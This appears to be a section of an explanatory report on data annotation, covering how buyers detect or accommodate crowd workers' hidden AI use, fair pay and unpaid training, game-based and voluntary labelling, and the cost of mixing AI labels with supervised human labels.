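The checks described so far are meant to catch people who use AI, or to make AI use unprofitable. Some researchers think buyers should instead change the work, by letting people use AI openly, offering work that people want to do themselves, or no longer paying people for labels that an AI model could supply.

### What policing looks like in practice

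The survey by Velutharambath and colleagues shows how researchers police AI use. It ran from August 2025 to March 2026 and drew 155 usable responses, mostly from language technology researchers. Of the 100 respondents who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-made text. The rate was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some less experienced respondents had missed it.

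Of those 44 researchers, 41 had expected AI use and 31 had taken precautions. Most of the 31 relied on warnings (21) or attention checks (19), and fewer disabled copying and pasting (10). As noted earlier, AI models pass attention checks easily, and requests not to use AI do little on their own. But the survey can't show how often precautions fail, because researchers whose precautions worked would have had no AI-made text to notice.

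Twenty-eight of the 44 recognised AI use partly by writing style, and 28 partly by unusually fast completion. Only five used detection software. Despite this weak evidence, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers, while 13 took no action against anyone. Researchers who worry about AI use were probably more likely to answer the survey, so it may overstate how common these experiences are.

Only 14 of the 120 respondents who answered a question about acceptable uses said AI use by crowd workers is never acceptable. Sixty-one accepted it in some cases, such as polishing grammar, looking up facts or checking an AI model's draft. Nine of all 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in the survey itself.

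### Letting people use AI openly

*Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, argues that banning workers from using AI is futile because detectors can't keep up with improving models. It adds that crowd workers have long used scripts and other tools, and that workers on platforms with bans could fall behind those who learn to work with AI. It predicts that annotators will become auditors who check AI-generated labels. It recommends that platforms supply the tools, train workers to use them, offer a qualification for using them well, and promote transparency so that buyers can identify workers they trust.

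The opinion piece doesn't propose that platforms require disclosure. Velutharambath and colleagues come closer, suggesting that when a buyer allows some AI use, there should be a record of which tool each person used, for what, and how heavily they relied on it. A buyer with accurate records could separate the AI-assisted labels and correct for their bias, which is impossible when people hide their AI use.

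Some evidence suggests that people are more honest about AI use when nobody has forbidden it. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, assuming all the admissions were true, about 57% of the ChatGPT users who faced no request or obstacle admitted using it, compared with about one in eight of the users who were told not to use AI.

Honest disclosure is harder to get from annotators when it affects their pay. In the earlier example, a careful batch sells for $12 and an AI-made one is worth $3 to the buyer. If the buyer pays $3 for batches that annotators declare as AI-made, declaring one costs the annotator $9. If the buyer pays $12 for every batch to encourage honesty, using AI is $9 more profitable than working carefully. A buyer who wants both honest disclosure and careful work therefore still needs audits.

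Even full disclosure doesn't recover what the person would have thought without the AI. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people still followed GPT-4's suggestions when the page disclosed their source. They were also more confident in their understanding of the task than people who worked without help. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because they were no more likely to fail simple comprehension questions. People also took longer with the suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per quotation compared with 54 without them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

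In the running example, 65% of people prefer the short answer A and the AI model prefers B. If annotators see the model's choice first and 60% of those who would have chosen A choose B instead, only 26% choose A. A buyer who knows that every label was AI-assisted still can't recover the 65% figure without knowing how many annotators switched. Finding that out requires labels from people who haven't seen the model's choice.

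Auditors also have little reason to check a good model's work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* points out that when an AI model is very accurate, accepting its suggestions usually looks correct, so paying people for accuracy becomes extremely expensive. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, and careful checking catches four-fifths of its errors, raising accuracy to 99%. If checking costs the annotator 50 cents an item, the buyer must pay $12.50 per correct answer for the four-point gain to cover that cost. If the model were right only 70% of the time, $2.08 would be enough.

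The paper proposes auditing with a small fraction of specially designed tasks. For example, a buyer could plant a wrong suggestion in one item in ten and pay $6.25 for each one caught. That just covers the cost of careful checking, and the buyer pays an average of 50 cents an item. This should work for factual errors. For matters of taste, the buyer would need suggestions that nearly everyone agrees are wrong, which are as hard to find as good golden questions.

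People can use AI openly without their work becoming alike. In a randomised trial, *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI*, people rewarded for originality produced more varied writing as a group than people rewarded for quality alone. They did this by using AI differently rather than giving it up. A buyer of example answers could pay for variety in the same way. But paying for original preference labels would be a mistake, because it would reward people for claiming to prefer the worse answer.

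### Work that people want to do

Santy and colleagues think buyers should design work so that shortcuts feel unnecessary, instead of "aggressively policing AI use". They argued this in *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (2025), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML. In their view, good data record what people do naturally, such as editing Wikipedia or answering a question on Reddit.

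They argue that outside rewards crowd out this natural interest. In the experiment with preschool children, those who expected a reward also produced slightly worse drawings. Santy and colleagues explain such effects with two psychological theories. One holds that people infer their motives from their own behaviour, so someone paid for a task may conclude that they do it for the money. The other holds that people lose interest when rewards make a task feel like an obligation. As interest fades, platforms raise pay and tighten control, which weakens it further. If this is right, more audits could increase the temptation to use AI.

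Games are the main alternative proposed. In the ESP Game, launched in 2004, thousands of people tagged images for fun, producing millions of labels that helped Google improve its image search. CommonsenseQA 2.0 later added scores and competition to writing difficult questions. Zooniverse, where volunteers help with scientific research, and Foldit, a game about folding proteins, have kept people involved for years.

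Santy and colleagues concede that they know of no game that has supplied machine learning data over a long period. Researchers rarely know how to design a good game, and a game that appeals to some cultures or personalities may bore others, which would skew the data. Paying players could also undermine their interest, so Santy and colleagues suggest rewarding them afterwards without promising a reward in advance.

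The evidence for crowding out also fits paid annotation poorly. The children already liked drawing, but few people compare chatbot answers as a hobby, so there may be little interest for pay to crowd out. Wikipedia's editors choose their own subjects and can leave if they dislike the work. Many annotators do the work for money. In *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), need for money was the main motive, named by 557 respondents. Of the 599 who reported their platform earnings for the previous month, nearly half had made less than $30.

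Another of Santy and colleagues' examples, the robot vacuum cleaner, is more promising for preference labels. It collects data on the layout of a home while it cleans, so its owner supplies data without extra work. A chatbot could similarly ask its users now and then which of two answers they prefer. A user who wants a good answer has a reason to choose honestly and no financial reason to consult another chatbot.

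If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and its developer asks users for a comparison in 1% of them, a 10% response rate would yield 1,000 labels a day, or 100,000 in just over three months. But many users would click without reading, and only a company with a popular product could do this.

Expertise is harder to obtain this way. The developer can't easily tell which users are nurses, or ask one to spend an afternoon writing a grading rubric. Users may also resent supplying free data. Santy and colleagues note that some contributors to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, changed or deleted their posts to protest the use of their work to train AI. Voluntary schemes therefore seem best suited to collecting everyday preferences, and buyers will still have to pay for most specialist work.

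### Deadlines and unpaid training

For paid work, buyers can at least remove conditions that penalize careful answers. *Are We The Baddies?* (2025), a paper about online survey research, suggests that researchers who complain about poor answers may be getting the data they deserve. It recommends adequate pay, partly because this shows participants that their answers matter.

Annotators often complain about unpaid time as well as low rates. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour. About a quarter were not paid for training, and 53% were not paid for taking qualification tests. Most had to meet estimated times for tasks, and more than half of them said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. The groups recruited through social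 media and worker networks, so dissatisfied people may be overrepresented.

One worker, employed by the vendor Telus, described having five minutes to check a video that could last three hours, with no pay for extra time. At $15 an hour, that task pays $1.25. Someone who spends ten minutes on it therefore earns $7.50 an hour, while someone who finishes in five minutes by asking a chatbot for a summary earns $15 an hour. If the vendor paid for all the time worked, both would earn $15 an hour and the shortcut would bring no extra money, but the vendor would need another way to stop people from working slowly on purpose.

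Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch, for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that they could keep working past a task's time limit at a lower rate, but that some projects paid nothing if they hadn't finished when the extra time ran out. One worker, a teacher with a PhD, spent two hours correcting a document and faced losing all the pay because of one error they couldn't find.

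Unpaid training also favours people who use AI. AlgorithmWatch interviewed John, a British doctoral student who did about 36 hours of paid work for Outlier and 12 hours of unpaid training. At the starting rate of $15 an hour, that averages $11.25 an hour, and the training hours would have earned $180 if paid. In the earlier example, a careful annotator who makes $2 a batch would need 90 batches to recover that $180, while an AI user who makes $11 would need 17. If the project ended after 50 batches, only the AI user would have recovered it.

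These accounts describe rushing and lost pay, and it is only an inference that the same pressures lead people to use AI. Two researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues said that AI use is less common when tasks are meaningful, pay is fair or people have enough time, but the paper leaves open whether working conditions encourage AI use. The contractor who told Cox about needing "a little boost" blamed a joyless job, which better pay might not fix.

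Some vendors promise better terms. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a public set of preference labels, reports that one of its vendors, Translated, pays active annotators at least the local minimum wage and lets them appeal against bad reviews. Translated also limits new sign-ups and matches people with jobs so that they spend less unpaid time looking for work. The other vendor, Scale AI, cites several standards for fair pay. Yet workers on Outlier, which Scale owns, told AlgorithmWatch that they earned as little as $4 an hour once they counted unpaid time. A buyer who wants good conditions should therefore ask vendors for records of hours and pay as well as their policies.

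### Buying fewer human labels

A buyer can also get AI labels directly and spend the money saved on better human ones. One respondent to the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues said that if AI is going to do the task, "the researcher can just use the LLM directly". Another preferred a small in-house group whose work they could check at random. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend considering laboratory or supervised online sessions when a study depends on genuine human answers.

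The saving depends on knowing which comparisons people judge better than AI models do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that people outperformed AI models by more on subjective comparisons than on objective ones, so the subjective ones are a sensible place to start. In an illustrative case, a buyer has 100,000 comparisons, of which 80,000 are easy and 20,000 are hard. On the easy ones, an AI model and a careful person each agree with the majority of people 90% of the time. On the hard ones, the model does so 55% of the time and the person 75%.

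An AI label costs one cent and a vendor's label costs $5, but annotators secretly copy 30% of the vendor's labels from the model. A supervised label costs $12.50, which covers ten minutes of work at $50 an hour plus 50% for supervision.

| What the buyer orders | Cost | Labels that match the majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI labels only | $1,000 | 83.0% |
| Vendor labels for everything | $500,000 | 85.8% |
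| AI labels, with vendor labels for the hard fifth | $101,000 | 85.8% |
| AI labels, with supervised labels for the hard fifth | $251,000 | 87.0% |

Most of the saving comes from not paying people to label comparisons where they add nothing. A buyer who orders vendor labels only for the hard fifth of comparisons gets the same accuracy as one who orders them for all comparisons, at about a fifth of the cost.

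Supervision then costs another $150,000 and corrects about 1,200 labels, or $125 each. Copied errors all push the reward model in the same direction, which makes the expense easier to justify than if the errors were harmless. Supervision is also worth more when AI use is more common. If annotators copied 84% of the vendor's labels, supervision would correct about 3,400 labels at about $45 each.

The main difficulty is that the buyer has to know which comparisons are hard. A model's confidence is an unreliable guide, because a model biased towards long answers may give wrong answers with high confidence. Suppose the comparisons classed as easy include 4,000 about condolence letters, and people would reject the model's choice on 80% of them. The buyer would not normally send these to a person. A random check of 2,000 easy comparisons, costing $25,000, would include about 100 of the condolence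 letter comparisons and reveal about 80 disagreements, but the buyer would still have to think of looking at condolence letters separately.

Supervised work is feasible on this scale. Labelling 20,000 comparisons at ten minutes each takes about 3,300 hours, or four weeks for 21 full-time people. Salaried workers earn nothing extra by finishing early and have a steady job to lose. They can still get bored and guess, so the buyer would need to repeat some comparisons to check that their choices are consistent.

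A small group also gives each person's taste more influence. With 21 people, one annotator with unusual preferences supplies nearly 5% of the human labels, compared with 0.1% in a project with 1,000 people. The buyer could instead bring in 210 people for two days each, which would dilute individual tastes but require training ten times as many people. Finding that many specialists who can attend supervised sessions would be harder, particularly for work that needs nurses or lawyers in several languages.
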